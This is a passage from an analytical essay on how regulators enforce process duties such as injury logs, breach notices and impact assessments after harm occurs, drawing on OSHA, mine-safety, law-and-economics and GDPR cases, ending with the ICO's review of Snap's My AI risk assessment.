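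Almost all of that money was for record-keeping violations. OSHA alleged 130 wilful breaches at $10,000 each, and 129 of them concerned injury and illness records. The company had left 128 injuries out of its logs for 1983 to 1985 and had failed to keep the required details on cases of asbestos-related disease. The other wilful charge was for making workers sniff the air to find leaks of phosgene, a potentially fatal gas. The fines for hazards that OSHA classed as serious, such as faulty valves and missing alarms, totalled only $72,000.

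Union Carbide made much the same point, saying that most of the charges involved paperwork, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fines against Union Carbide may signal tougher Reagan policy*. Brock had already answered this objection by calling accurate records the "cornerstone" of a safety programme, and OSHA argued that the plant could not set sensible safety goals using false injury figures. Both claims are reasonable, but unrecorded sprains and cuts had little to do with why the chemical escaped, so the charges are a clear example of a hook. The company later agreed to pay $408,500 to settle 556 alleged violations at two plants, according to Associated Press' *Union Carbide to Pay $408,500 Fine to Settle Health, Safety Violations* (1987). That was a little over a quarter of what OSHA had originally sought.

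Other cases followed quickly. GAO counted $10 million in initial penalties against 65 employers for significant record-keeping violations between January 1986 and September 1987. In 1984 and 1985 combined, eight employers had faced a total of $17,000 in such penalties. Nine of the 65 had previously avoided a full inspection because their logs showed low injury rates.

In the largest case of the period, OSHA proposed fining the meatpacker IBP $2.59 million for leaving 1,038 injuries and illnesses out of the log at its plant in Dakota City, Nebraska (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Fines Meatpacker $2.59 Million*). The workers' union had complained that IBP kept two sets of logs and gave OSHA the one with fewer injuries (Los Angeles Times, *Injury Rate Soaring, Workers at Meatpacking Plant Say*). IBP settled this and related safety citations for $975,000, according to the agreement published by OSHA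 (1988).

Large penalties usually depended on proof that the employer had acted wilfully, which was harder to establish than a gap in the log. In the Caterpillar case, OSHA sought $4,000 for each of 170 injuries that it said the company's Aurora, Illinois, plant had failed to record in 1986. The commission agreed that 167 entries were missing. It was troubled that the plant's doctor had begun to narrow the recording criteria in June 1983, two months after OSHA's field manual set out the records check, but it found no solid evidence that he or his managers had meant to avoid an inspection. It attributed the omissions to neglect and rated their gravity as low, because a missing entry is only remotely connected to the chance of an accident. The final penalty was $25,625, or about $153 per injury.

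OSHA did better against Kaspar Wire Works, a Texas manufacturer that had left 86.5% of its injuries out of its log in 1988 and 1989. The 357 missing injuries included at least eight finger amputations. The company had recorded them all in a separate first-aid log, so it knew about them, and OSHA had trained its record-keepers. Its low official injury rate had spared it a full inspection three times before. The company argued that it had nothing to gain from the omissions, since its official rate for 1988 and 1989 was too high for another exemption. In *Kaspar Wire Works, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that OSHA did not need to prove a motive. It upheld a separate penalty for each missing injury and a total of $224,050, which also covered some safety violations.

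*Willful record keeping violations lead to major OSHA fines, offer lessons* quotes a specialist named Whitmore, who recalled a "frenzy" of record-keeping citations in the mid-1980s and "practically nothing" in the 1990s until two cases late in the decade revived interest.

### Six months to bring a charge

OSHA may not issue a citation more than six months after "the occurrence of any violation". For decades it treated a missing log entry as a violation that continued for as long as the employer had to keep the log. OSHA could therefore still fine an employer in 2006 for failing to record an injury in 2002.

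The D.C. Circuit rejected this view in *AKM LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2012). Inspectors had visited AKM, a construction firm trading as Volks Constructors, on 10 May 2006. They found incomplete injury reports and missing log entries going back to January 2002, and OSHA fined the firm $13,300. The most recent failures were less than two weeks old at the time of the visit, but OSHA did not issue the citations until 8 November, about ten days too late for even those failures.

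OSHA argued that an employer's duty to record an injury continued throughout the five years for which it must keep the record. The court replied that making a record and keeping it are separate duties, and that "one cannot keep what never existed". An employer has seven days to record an injury. If it misses that deadline, the violation occurs then, and OSHA has six months to issue a citation. Under OSHA's reading, the court reasoned, the agency could extend its own time limit indefinitely by requiring employers to keep records for longer. OSHA's lawyer had conceded that a thirty-year retention rule would allow a citation thirty years after the injury.

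Oddly, an employer that never records an injury can be cited for only about six months afterward, while one that records it and then shreds the page can be cited until six months after the five-year retention period ends.

All three judges agreed that the fines were invalid, but for different reasons. The majority relied mainly on the Act. Judge Garland relied on OSHA's regulations, which set a deadline for each entry and did not require employers to go back and fix old omissions. In his view, a differently worded rule could create a continuing duty. For example, he reasoned that an employer required to train workers before they handle asbestos remains in breach for as long as untrained workers are exposed to it, so the time limit does not begin to run. The majority also accepted that OSHA might be able to cite continuing failures to train workers or guard machines, because the danger persists.

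OSHA followed Garland's suggestion and in December 2016 issued a rule stating that the duty to record an injury continues throughout the five-year retention period. Supporters thought that employers could otherwise hide injuries by waiting, while opponents accused OSHA of rewriting a statute that a court had already interpreted. Congress repealed the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which allows it to cancel recent regulations by simple majority, and President Trump signed the repeal on 3 April 2017. The Act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a new law permits it.

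In *Delek Refining v. OSHRC*, also in December 2016, the federal appeals court for Texas followed the reasoning in *AKM* and threw out citations against a refinery that had failed to resolve recommendations from old hazard analyses and safety audits. The court held that OSHA had issued the citations too late.

Time limits matter particularly for hooks because officials look for the breach only after a harm has occurred. If a firm skips a required record in January and an accident happens the following December, a six-month limit has expired before anyone starts to investigate. Routine checks may also come too late. OSHA audited injury logs about two years after the incidents, according to a GAO finding reported by Reliable Plant. If the AKM rule had applied in earlier decades, most of the record-keeping charges against Union Carbide and Kaspar Wire would have failed, because OSHA brought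 them months or years after the missing entries were due.

Legislators can avoid this problem by setting a longer time limit, by stating expressly that the duty continues until the firm performs it, or by starting the limitation period when the authority discovers the breach. OSHA argued for a discovery rule early in the AKM case but later dropped the argument. Even after the time limit for a record-keeping charge has passed, OSHA could still use an old log to show that an employer knew of a hazard, provided that it brought the charge over the hazard itself in time.

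### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy, killed 29 miners. Coal mines have their own safety law and regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Under that law, mine examiners must check for hazards before and during each shift and record them in a book that inspectors and miners can read.

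MSHA concluded that the company had kept two sets of books. Managers entered some hazards in internal production and maintenance reports but left them out of the official examination book. Like Kaspar Wire's first-aid log, the internal reports helped to prove that the official record was incomplete. They also showed that managers had known of dangers they did not disclose to inspectors.

Hughie Stover, the mine's head of security, was the first person to stand trial. When inspectors arrived, guards at the gate had been radioing warnings underground, which gave people there time to hide or fix violations. Stover told investigators that company policy forbade such warnings, although he had ordered the guards to give them. He also told a subordinate to dispose of thousands of pages of security records. In October 2011 a jury convicted him of making false statements and trying to destroy documents,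 and he received three years in prison. These were offences against the investigation, not breaches of a routine process obligation, but they were comparatively simple to prove because prosecutors had to show what he said and did, without establishing what caused the explosion.

Prosecutors charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, with conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards and to obstruct MSHA. They also charged him with making false statements to the SEC and investors, because after the explosion Massey had said it did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with all regulations at all times. In December 2015 the jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the safety standards and acquitted him of the other charges. He received the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in January 2017.

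A charge about a document or disclosure can be as hard to prove as the underlying wrong when it depends on what a statement meant and what an executive believed. The false-statement counts against Blankenship failed, and although the jurors did not have to give reasons, the wording of the statements probably mattered. A company can break rules every week and still claim to be striving to follow them, so prosecutors had to show that the statements were false and that Blankenship knew it. They would not have faced either difficulty in proving that a log entry was missing.

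Records were nevertheless important to the conviction. Blankenship had received daily reports of the mine's safety violations, which made it difficult to argue that he did not know about them, and prosecutors also had recordings he had made of his own telephone calls. The documents were more useful as evidence for the safety charge than as the basis of separate charges. The safety charge did not require prosecutors to prove that Blankenship had caused the explosion, which would have been harder to establish. It was also only a misdemeanour, whereas the failed false-statement charges were felonies with much longer maximum sentences.

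## Theories of why regulators charge process breaches, 1984 to 2010

OSHA's rules required BP to analyse hazards and train staff before any accident, but the agency imposed its largest fines after 15 people had died at Texas City. Between 1984 and 2010, economists and legal scholars examined when an authority should enforce safety duties before harm occurs, when it should wait, and how firms respond to each policy. Most wrote about accidents or corporate crime in general, so their conclusions need some adjustment before they apply to process obligations in technology law.

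In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared rules on how firms must behave with liability, which makes firms pay for the harm they do. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anybody would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when firms understand their risks better than officials do, but rules work better when an accident could bankrupt the firm or when victims could not tell who had harmed them.

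Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of a leak that would do $100 million of damage, and a yearly inspection costing $500,000 would prevent it. The inspection is worth the money, because the expected damage is $1 million a year. But if the owner has only $30 million, its expected loss from lawsuits is at most $300,000 a year, so it saves money by skipping the inspection. If victims would sue successfully only half the time, the expected loss falls to $150,000.

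A rule requiring the inspection would solve the problem if the regulator knew the inspection was worthwhile. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right level of care. Regulators lack perfect information, and firms discount liability because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is therefore generally better.

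A hook is a rule made in advance but enforced after something goes wrong. It can make lawsuits and prosecutions more likely to succeed, because the required records help show who did what. It does little about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, since a firm bankrupted by a leak cannot pay a record-keeping fine either.

Management-based regulation requires the firm to write the safety plan, which reduces the regulator's information problem because the firm knows its own plant. According to Coglianese and Lazer, this makes the relationship between government and business far more complex than it is under most regulation, because regulators need to intervene at several stages of production. An authority that reads the plan only after an accident avoids most of these interventions, but it cannot correct a bad plan in time.

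### Checking everyone or investigating harms

Authorities can look for offences by monitoring or by investigating. An inspector who monitors chooses which firms to visit without knowing what they have done. An investigator starts from a reported offence and can put more effort into serious cases. Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, analysed how an authority should combine the two.

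A simplified version of the problem needs only a few symbols. Let *m* be the chance that monitoring catches an offence, which is the same for small and large offences. Let *i* be the chance that an investigation catches an offence that monitoring missed. The authority can choose a different *i* for each level of harm. It also chooses a fine, *f*, up to some legal maximum. The expected penalty for an offence is then:

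[*m* + (1 − *m*) × *i*] × *f*

Suppose the authority wants the expected penalty to equal the harm, monitoring catches one offence in ten, and the maximum fine is 1,000. An offence that does harm of 30 needs a fine of 300, because 0.1 × 300 = 30. The authority has no reason to investigate it, since raising the fine is cheaper than paying investigators. Monitoring alone is enough for harms up to 100, where the fine reaches its maximum. For an offence that does harm of 400, the authority must impose the maximum fine and catch 40% of offenders. Monitoring catches 10%, so investigators must catch a third of the remaining 90%.

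Mookherjee and Png's main result is that when some offences go unreported or investigation is too costly, an authority should deter small offences by monitoring alone, with fines that rise with severity. For large offences, it should set the maximum fine and vary how often it investigates. Fines for small offences need to be graduated because monitoring cannot distinguish between offences in advance. If every offence carried the maximum fine, a firm that had already committed a small one would have little reason not to commit a larger one.

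A missing log is usually a small offence, so this reasoning favours routine checks and modest fines. When the obligation is used as a hook, nobody checks until harm occurs. If a typical firm is investigated once in 50 years and keeping a log costs 5 a year, the penalty for a missing log must exceed 250 for keeping one to save the firm money, and it must be higher still if investigators sometimes overlook the gap.

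Hooks add almost nothing to the authority's costs, however, because officials already investigating an accident can simply ask for the log. *Al Capone's Revenge* makes a similar point about "detour" prosecutions, in which investigators come across a lesser crime while looking for a greater one. Such prosecutions cost less than separate investigations and probably succeed more often. They also suit offences such as perjury and tax evasion, which are too common to prosecute systematically but too important to ignore.

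### How large the penalty for a missing log must be

A firm under investigation may also be better off without a log. Suppose the fine for the substantive offence is 100, and the authority has a 0.6 chance of proving the offence if the firm kept a log and a 0.2 chance if it did not. The firm's expected fine is 60 with a log and 20 without one, so keeping no log saves it 40.

If the authority has a 0.9 chance of proving that the log is missing, the penalty for that breach must exceed 40 ÷ 0.9, or about 44.4, to remove the gain from not having one. At 44.4, the firm expects to pay 60 with or without the log. At a penalty of 20, it expects to pay 38 without the log, so destroying the log or never creating it would still be cheaper.

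An adverse inference reduces the penalty needed, because it makes the substantive offence easier to prove when the log is missing.

| Chance of proving the offence without a log | Firm's gain from having no log | Penalty needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 44.4 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 33.3 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the inference raises the chance above 0.6, the firm is better off keeping a log even with no separate penalty for lacking one. An authority with a weak record-keeping fine could therefore rely on the inference instead, as long as courts apply it consistently.

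The GDPR's maximum fines are close to the level this example requires. For the online pharmacy, the maximum was €40 million for inadequate security and €20 million for having no record of processing. With a €40 million security fine and the same probabilities, the record-keeping penalty would have to exceed about €17.8 million, which the law allows. But the total is capped at €40 million, so the record-keeping penalty would count only when the security charge failed. It would then have to exceed about €22.2 million, which is more than the maximum. (This assumes that success on one charge does not affect the chance of success on the other.) An adverse inference that raised the 0.2 probability to 0.3 would lower the figure to about €19 million, just within the limit.

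The example leaves out the log's value for safety. A log that reveals a failing pump may prevent an accident and therefore an investigation. Since the firm expects to pay 60 per investigation with a log and 20 without one, the log would have to prevent more than two-thirds of investigations to be worth keeping for that reason alone. Accidents also destroy equipment and injure staff, so the firm's real incentive to keep a useful log is stronger.

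It also leaves out the chance of an investigation. If that chance is the same with and without a log, it does not affect the 44.4, because all the fines arise within an investigation. It matters once the cost of keeping the log is included, since the firm pays that every year. If the log costs 1 a year and the firm has a 1-in-20 chance of being investigated, the penalty must exceed 66.7. At 1 in 100, it must exceed 155.6. Getting a rarely investigated firm to keep a log therefore requires either a very large penalty or occasional routine checks.

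Finally, the example ignores honest error. A firm that loses its log in a fire or a software change faces the same penalty as a firm that shredded the evidence. An adverse inference is particularly harsh on a firm whose lost log would have cleared it. Authorities can reduce this problem by asking why the record is missing, but this makes the charge harder to prove. A heavy penalty for gaps may also lead a guilty firm to keep a false log, as managers did at Upper Big Branch.

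### Firms that fear their own monitoring

A firm that looks for wrongdoing among its employees may find evidence that can be used to convict the firm. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, showed that this can discourage monitoring altogether under strict liability, where a firm pays for its employees' wrongs regardless of what it did to prevent them. Monitoring reduces the firm's expected fines by deterring some employees, but it also increases them by making the remaining wrongs easier for the government to detect.

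In their example, employees commit five wrongs if the firm does not monitor them, and the government detects each with a probability of 1/5. With monitoring, employees commit only three, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. If the fine for each detected wrong is *F*, the firm expects to pay *F* without monitoring (5 × 1/5 × *F*) and 1.5*F* with it (3 × 1/2 × *F*), plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine widens this gap, which gives the firm more reason not to monitor.

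A firm's records can be used as evidence against it. Securities firms can record their brokers' telephone calls to detect fraud, and employees who know about the recordings may behave better, but the government can demand the recordings. Arlen and Kraakman cite the investment firm Princeton Newport, whose trading records led investigators to suspect illegal trades. Investigators later found evidence against the firm in its documents and taped calls.

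They therefore favour making liability depend partly on whether the firm carried out specific duties to monitor, investigate and report. Suppose a firm that monitors properly pays nothing for its employees' wrongs, while a firm that does not is fined twice the cost of monitoring for each detected wrong. With the same five wrongs and 1/5 chance of detection, a firm that does no monitoring expects to pay twice what monitoring would have cost, so it saves money by monitoring.

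If a firm that meets its duties is excused completely, it no longer pays for the harm its business causes and may expand a harmful activity too far. For most cases, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high penalty that is reduced for firms that meet their duties. A fully compliant firm would still pay an amount equal to the harm done divided by the probability of detection.

For example, suppose each wrong does harm of 10, monitoring costs 8, and the probability of detection is 1/2. A firm that monitors would pay 20 for each detected wrong. If it commits three wrongs, it would expect to pay 30 in fines, which equals the harm done, and 38 once monitoring is included. The fine for a firm that does not monitor must then exceed 38 per detected wrong. The difference between the two fines rewards monitoring, while the lower fine still makes a firm that monitors pay for the remaining harm.

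Such duties can also make a firm's threat to monitor its staff believable. A broker may not know whether anyone listens to the recordings, and a firm under strict liability might prefer not to listen once a wrong has occurred. If the law penalises the firm for failing to review them, the broker has more reason to expect a review.

Courts have to judge whether monitoring is adequate, which they can do more easily for a tape recorder than for the diligence of the person reviewing the tapes. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. They are less keen on duties about matters such as pay and promotion, because officials would struggle to tell legitimate incentives for good performance from incentives to break the law. For these, they generally prefer to make the firm pay for the harm and let it choose its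 own precautions.

Legislators could also remove firms' fear that their findings would be used against them by keeping those findings out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that these privileges did not create proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Privileges also prevent investigators from using the records as evidence.

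### Cosmetic compliance

US sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 reduce fines for companies with an "effective" compliance programme. The court multiplies a base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on the company's culpability, and a qualifying programme can cut the fine by up to 60%. Regulators and courts in other fields soon adopted similar policies.

Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies can easily imitate the signs of an effective compliance programme. A court can see a code of conduct, a training schedule and a telephone hotline, but after a violation it has difficulty judging whether they worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore gain some protection by adopting these features while changing little in its conduct. Honest companies have to adopt them too, because lacking them is dangerous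 when an employee breaks the law.

Krawiec also argued that lawyers and consultants have an interest in describing the law as more demanding than it is. Some people in the industry called the guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991". In sexual harassment cases, the Supreme Court had said that an anti-harassment policy was relevant to an employer's defence, but some lower courts treated the policy as sufficient evidence of reasonable care. Employers could then escape liability even for severe and repeated harassment.

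Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programmes worked. In one study, most of the 57 employees interviewed at four large Canadian companies said that their company's ethics code had not changed their behaviour. Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kinds of programme recommended in the guidelines, and none found that these programmes deterred violations. One compared US regulators' actions against 485 corporations from 1973 to 1980 and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. Another, published in 2002, found that the programmes had no effect on OSHA violations overall, but that companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeat violations. The researchers suspected that managers were using the programmes as window dressing.

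The correlation with wilful violations has other possible explanations. A company may adopt a programme because regulators have already caught it, and a programme that finds more violations may also lead regulators to more of them. Records can also affect whether a violation is classed as wilful, as Kaspar Wire's first-aid log did, so a company with good records may have more violations classed that way without behaving any worse.

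Krawiec objected mainly to giving companies credit for having a compliance programme, rather than to using process obligations as hooks for enforcement. A prosecutor who charges a company over a missing record gives no such credit, and an investigator can use a record as evidence even if the company created it for show. Her criticism applies most directly when training and compliance programmes are used to reduce a penalty, but it also applies when an authority accepts a complete file as proof of safety. Krawiec did not claim that every form of shared regulation must fail.

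Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted that relatively few empirical studies had examined management-based strategies, such as required planning, and that researchers had done little to bring the results together.

Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied 14 US states that had introduced management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the early 1990s. Plants had to examine their production processes and plan how to reduce pollution, but they generally did not have to carry out the plans. Bennear compared changes at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these rules. The rules were associated with a fall of about 30% in plants' releases of toxic chemicals and with more action to reduce pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years.

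This is stronger evidence than the correlations Krawiec reviewed, because it follows plants over time and compares them with plants under different rules. But the plants reported their own releases, so some of the fall could be under-reporting, and the states that adopted the rules may have differed in other ways. The study also measured the effect of requiring plans, not the effect of punishing a missing plan after an accident.

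Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined when companies keep promises to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the firms that most need a process obligation will probably comply only superficially when officials don't check until after a harm.

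The same researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about self-reporting in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). Companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators shifted enforcement effort away from them. Rewarding disclosure gives firms less reason to hide violations, whereas OSHA's records check had rewarded them for reporting low injury figures.

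### Pretexts and process crimes

In *Al Capone's Revenge*, Richman and Stuntz argue that the main problem with pretextual prosecution is the information that other people lose. They largely reject the usual complaint that it is unfair to the defendant, because the defendant did commit the lesser crime charged, and a person suspected of something worse is less likely to be wholly innocent than somebody chosen at random. Voters learn from a murder conviction that a murder took place, that the police solved it and that prosecutors could prove it. They learn none of this from a conviction for tax evasion, and other criminals may learn from it only that they should file their tax returns.

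Prosecutors also have an incentive to ignore this harm, because the individual prosecutor gets credit for the conviction while the whole justice system gradually loses public trust. An official at a data protection authority could be similarly tempted to settle for a quick fine over a missing data protection impact assessment.

The best reply comes partly from Richman and Stuntz themselves, who accept that pretextual charges do little damage when the public has other good sources of information. People in Chicago already knew what Capone did. When federal prosecutors in the 1960s charged one of his former gunmen over 563 game birds in his freezer, 539 more than the law allowed, the public still understood that he was not mainly a poacher. Where the public lacks such sources, a regulator can publish what it found about the harm, including what it could not prove. This is easier when the process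 breach is closely connected with the harm, as Siemens's false accounts were with its bribes, and harder when the missing record was the only way to find out what happened.

Murphy's *Manufacturing Crime* (2009) discusses what criminal lawyers call process crimes, which are offences against the justice process, such as perjury, contempt of court and lying to investigators. According to doc.surf's online encyclopedia entry *Process crime*, these offences appeal to prosecutors because they tend to be easier to prove than other crimes. They also often avoid time limits, because a suspect can commit one late in an investigation. The entry's other reason is that prosecutors can create the opportunity for the crime by calling a suspect before a grand jury or demanding documents.

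Prosecutors use some of these charges as substitutes for an offence they cannot prove. For example, they may charge a domestic abuser with dissuading a witness. Other charges, which Murphy called "obstinacy offenses", punish a defendant mainly for being stubborn. These are harder to defend as a way of reaching a hidden wrong, because there may be none.

One reply is that lying and destroying evidence are serious wrongs in themselves. Investigators cannot establish whether a company caused a harm if its staff can shred the records without being punished. This reply is weaker when officials already know the answer to a question and ask it hoping for a lie.

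Much of Murphy's criticism does not apply to record-keeping duties, because they exist before the investigation and apply to every firm in the same position. An OSHA inspector who finds that a company left an injury out of its log three years ago did not cause the omission. Time limits also protect firms, as they did in the AKM case.

The criticism does apply to duties that begin during an investigation. An authority could demand thousands of documents within a week and then charge the firm for missing the deadline, even if it found no other breach. Setting a realistic deadline and letting the firm challenge the demand would make it harder to use the charge merely to punish resistance.

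## Process duties in GDPR investigations, 2018 to 2026

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Some of its process duties apply before anything goes wrong, such as keeping a record of how a firm uses personal data, while others begin when a firm discovers a data breach, such as reporting it. Data protection authorities have used both kinds in investigations. When they fine a firm for both process and substantive violations, reporting and logging failures usually account for a small part of the total fine.

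### The duties and the two fine ceilings

The accountability principle in Article 5(2) applies to the GDPR's basic principles, which include using data lawfully and openly, keeping it no longer than necessary and protecting it. Other articles set more specific duties, and the maximum fine for breaching each is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Article | Duty | Maximum fine |
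|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Be able to demonstrate compliance with the basic principles | €20 million or 4% |
| 24 | Adopt measures that ensure compliance and make it possible to demonstrate it | None of its own |
| 25 | Build data protection into systems and, by default, use only the data needed | €10 million or 2% |
| 30 | Keep a record of processing activities | €10 million or 2% |
| 32 | Keep data secure and test the security measures regularly | €10 million or 2% |
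| 33 | Notify the authority of a breach within 72 hours, and log every breach | €10 million or 2% |
| 35 | Carry out a DPIA before high-risk processing | €10 million or 2% |
| 36 | Consult the authority first if the DPIA shows a high risk that the firm has not reduced | €10 million or 2% |
| 58 | Obey the authority's orders | €20 million or 4% |

Article 32 imposes both a substantive duty to have security appropriate to the risk and a procedural duty to test it. It does not mention staff training, but authorities treat training as one of the "organisational measures" it requires. The GDPR also lists security among its basic principles, in Article 5(1)(f), so an authority can penalise poor security under either of the regulation's two fine ceilings.

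Some missing documents can also expose a firm to a higher maximum fine. For example, if a firm has no data protection impact assessment and the authority can show that the firm is also unable to demonstrate compliance with a basic principle, it can charge a breach of Article 5(2), which doubles the maximum.

### Three Irish decisions on reporting and proof

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many large US technology companies under the GDPR because their main European offices are in Ireland. In 2017 Facebook introduced a video uploader that, combined with two other features, generated a digital key giving full access to another user's profile. Between 14 and 28 September 2018, attackers used this flaw to get into about 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in Europe. Facebook's Irish subsidiary, now called Meta Platforms Ireland, reported the breach on 28 September.

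In December 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Meta €251 million over a data breach. The DPC's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* divides the fine by GDPR article. Meta was fined €130 million for failing to build adequate protection into its systems and €110 million because its access tokens gave wider access than the features needed. Another €8 million was for omitting required information from the breach notice, including the kinds of people and data affected and the likely consequences. The remaining €3 million was for failing to record the breach at the time.

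The DPC therefore charged the notice and log failures separately, but they accounted for only 4.4% of the total fine. It evidently considered the design failures far more serious. The legal ceilings do not explain the difference, because all four charges fall under the same limit of 2% of turnover, which for Meta was more than €2 billion. According to the DPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta €251 Million* (2024), the log must allow the authority to verify compliance, so a missing log also weakens the investigation.

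In an earlier case, the DPC fined the same company, Meta, only for being unable to prove its compliance. Meta had sent the DPC 12 breach notices between June and December 2018, and the DPC examined whether Meta had kept users' data secure and whether it could show that it had. The DPC's *Inquiry concerning 12 Facebook personal data breaches* (2022) reports a €17 million fine for breaches of Articles 5(2) and 24(1), and no finding that the security was inadequate. Meta lacked measures that would have let it "readily demonstrate" the protection it used in practice.

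In this decision, the violation was Meta's failure to readily show what its security was, as it was required to do, so the DPC did not have to prove that weak security caused the 12 breaches. But users did not learn whether their data had been safe, and Meta could say that the fine was about "record keeping practices from 2018" and not a failure to protect people's information, as reported by The Verge Today. Richman and Stuntz's complaint that pretextual charges leave the public uninformed applies well here.

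The third decision concerned a late breach notification. A bug in Twitter's Android app made protected accounts public when their owners changed their email address, so strangers could read posts meant for approved followers. Twitter's Irish company notified the DPC on 8 January 2019, and the DPC opened an inquiry two weeks later. According to the DPC's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* (2020), the inquiry examined the notification and not the substantive issues behind the breach. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Twitter International Company* records a fine of €450,000 for notifying late and documenting the breach inadequately.

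The inquiry into whether Twitter met the 72-hour deadline took a little under two years and produced a decision of nearly 200 pages, according to Inside Privacy's *Twitter Fine*. Part of the difficulty was deciding when the 72 hours had begun. Twitter's US parent, which handled the data for the Irish company, learned of the bug first. The DPC concluded that the Irish company should have known of the breach by 3 January at the latest.

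Disagreement among regulators also prolonged the case. The DPC sent its draft decision to the other EU authorities in May 2020, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those authorities together, settled the resulting dispute in November. IAPP's *Irish DPC finalizes 450K euro GDPR fine against Twitter* reports that some authorities wanted the DPC to focus more on Twitter's security and less on the late notice. Because the charge was narrow, the DPC did not have to prove that the security was inadequate, but some authorities still questioned whether it should have tried.

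### Interserve and the untrained employee

On 30 March 2020, attackers sent a phishing email to the accounts team of a company in the British construction group Interserve. One employee forwarded it to a colleague, who opened it and installed malware. Interserve's antivirus program reported that it had removed the malware, and nobody checked whether it had. By 2 May the attackers had compromised 283 systems and encrypted databases holding the bank details, health information and other personal data of up to 113,000 current and former employees.

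The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Interserve £4.4 million in 2022 for inadequate security. The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* lists seven failings, including outdated operating systems and too many staff with wide access rights. The fourth concerned staff training. The employee who forwarded the phishing email had received no data protection training. The ICO acknowledged that the employee who opened it had been trained, but still concluded that the gap had exposed Interserve to this kind of attack.

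The ICO accepted that none of the seven failings, including the training failure, had by itself necessarily caused the incident or been serious enough to justify a penalty. Together they had materially increased the risk of an attack and the damage it could do. The ICO therefore used the missing training to strengthen the security charge, without having to prove that a trained employee would have deleted the email.

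For each of Interserve's seven failings, the ICO cited an internal policy or standard that the company had not followed. Interserve's training policy, for instance, required it to train employees to protect information. The ICO also judged each failing against published guidance or industry standards, so having fewer policies would not have helped Interserve much.

The ICO also put the burden of producing evidence on Interserve. When asked about penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, the company produced records of annual automated scans but no evidence of a penetration test in the two years before the attack. The ICO treated this lack of evidence as a failure to test.

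The process failures also increased the fine. The ICO started at £4 million and took off £500,000 for the repairs Interserve made afterwards. It then added £1 million for the company's degree of responsibility, citing its size, its failure to carry out its policies and the low cost of some of the missing precautions. A £100,000 reduction for cooperation brought the fine to £4.4 million. The ICO had already referred Interserve to its security guidance after two smaller breaches at the company in 2019, and had once stressed training staff to deal with phishing.

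Interserve told ITPro it "strongly disputes" that its staff and incident response were complacent. ITPro's article, *UK outsourcer Interserve fined £4.4 million for litany of data protection failings*, also reports the company's concern that the ICO had not followed a fair process.

### Snap's five risk assessments

In 2023 Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, added a chatbot called My AI, which used OpenAI's technology. It offered the chatbot to paying subscribers on 27 February and to all UK users, many of them children aged 13 to 17, on 19 April. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) investigated how Snap had assessed the risks. No data breach had prompted the investigation, so the ICO was enforcing the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as a stand-alone obligation.

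The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) shows in unusual detail how an authority can use a DPIA to obtain other documents. Snap at first declined to share its assessment, calling it a "live document". On 19 May the ICO issued a formal notice demanding every version. Snap sent the latest version a week later, then redacted copies of three earlier ones, and complete copies on 5 June. The ICO also demanded copies of the internal documents that the assessments listed under "Resources".

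In all four versions of its assessment, Snap concluded that the risk to users aged 13 to 17 remained high after its protective measures, and accepted that risk. Under Article 36, a firm that reaches this conclusion must consult the authority before it starts processing the data, and Snap had not done so. In October 2023, the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) announced a provisional finding that the pre-launch assessment was inadequate, particularly on the risks to children. The ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced an assessment that the ICO accepted.

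Snap replied that the "high" rating was a clerical error. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had rated the risk as medium at meetings in late February, but that somebody had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed the mistake in later versions. The ICO pointed out that Snap had described its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation.

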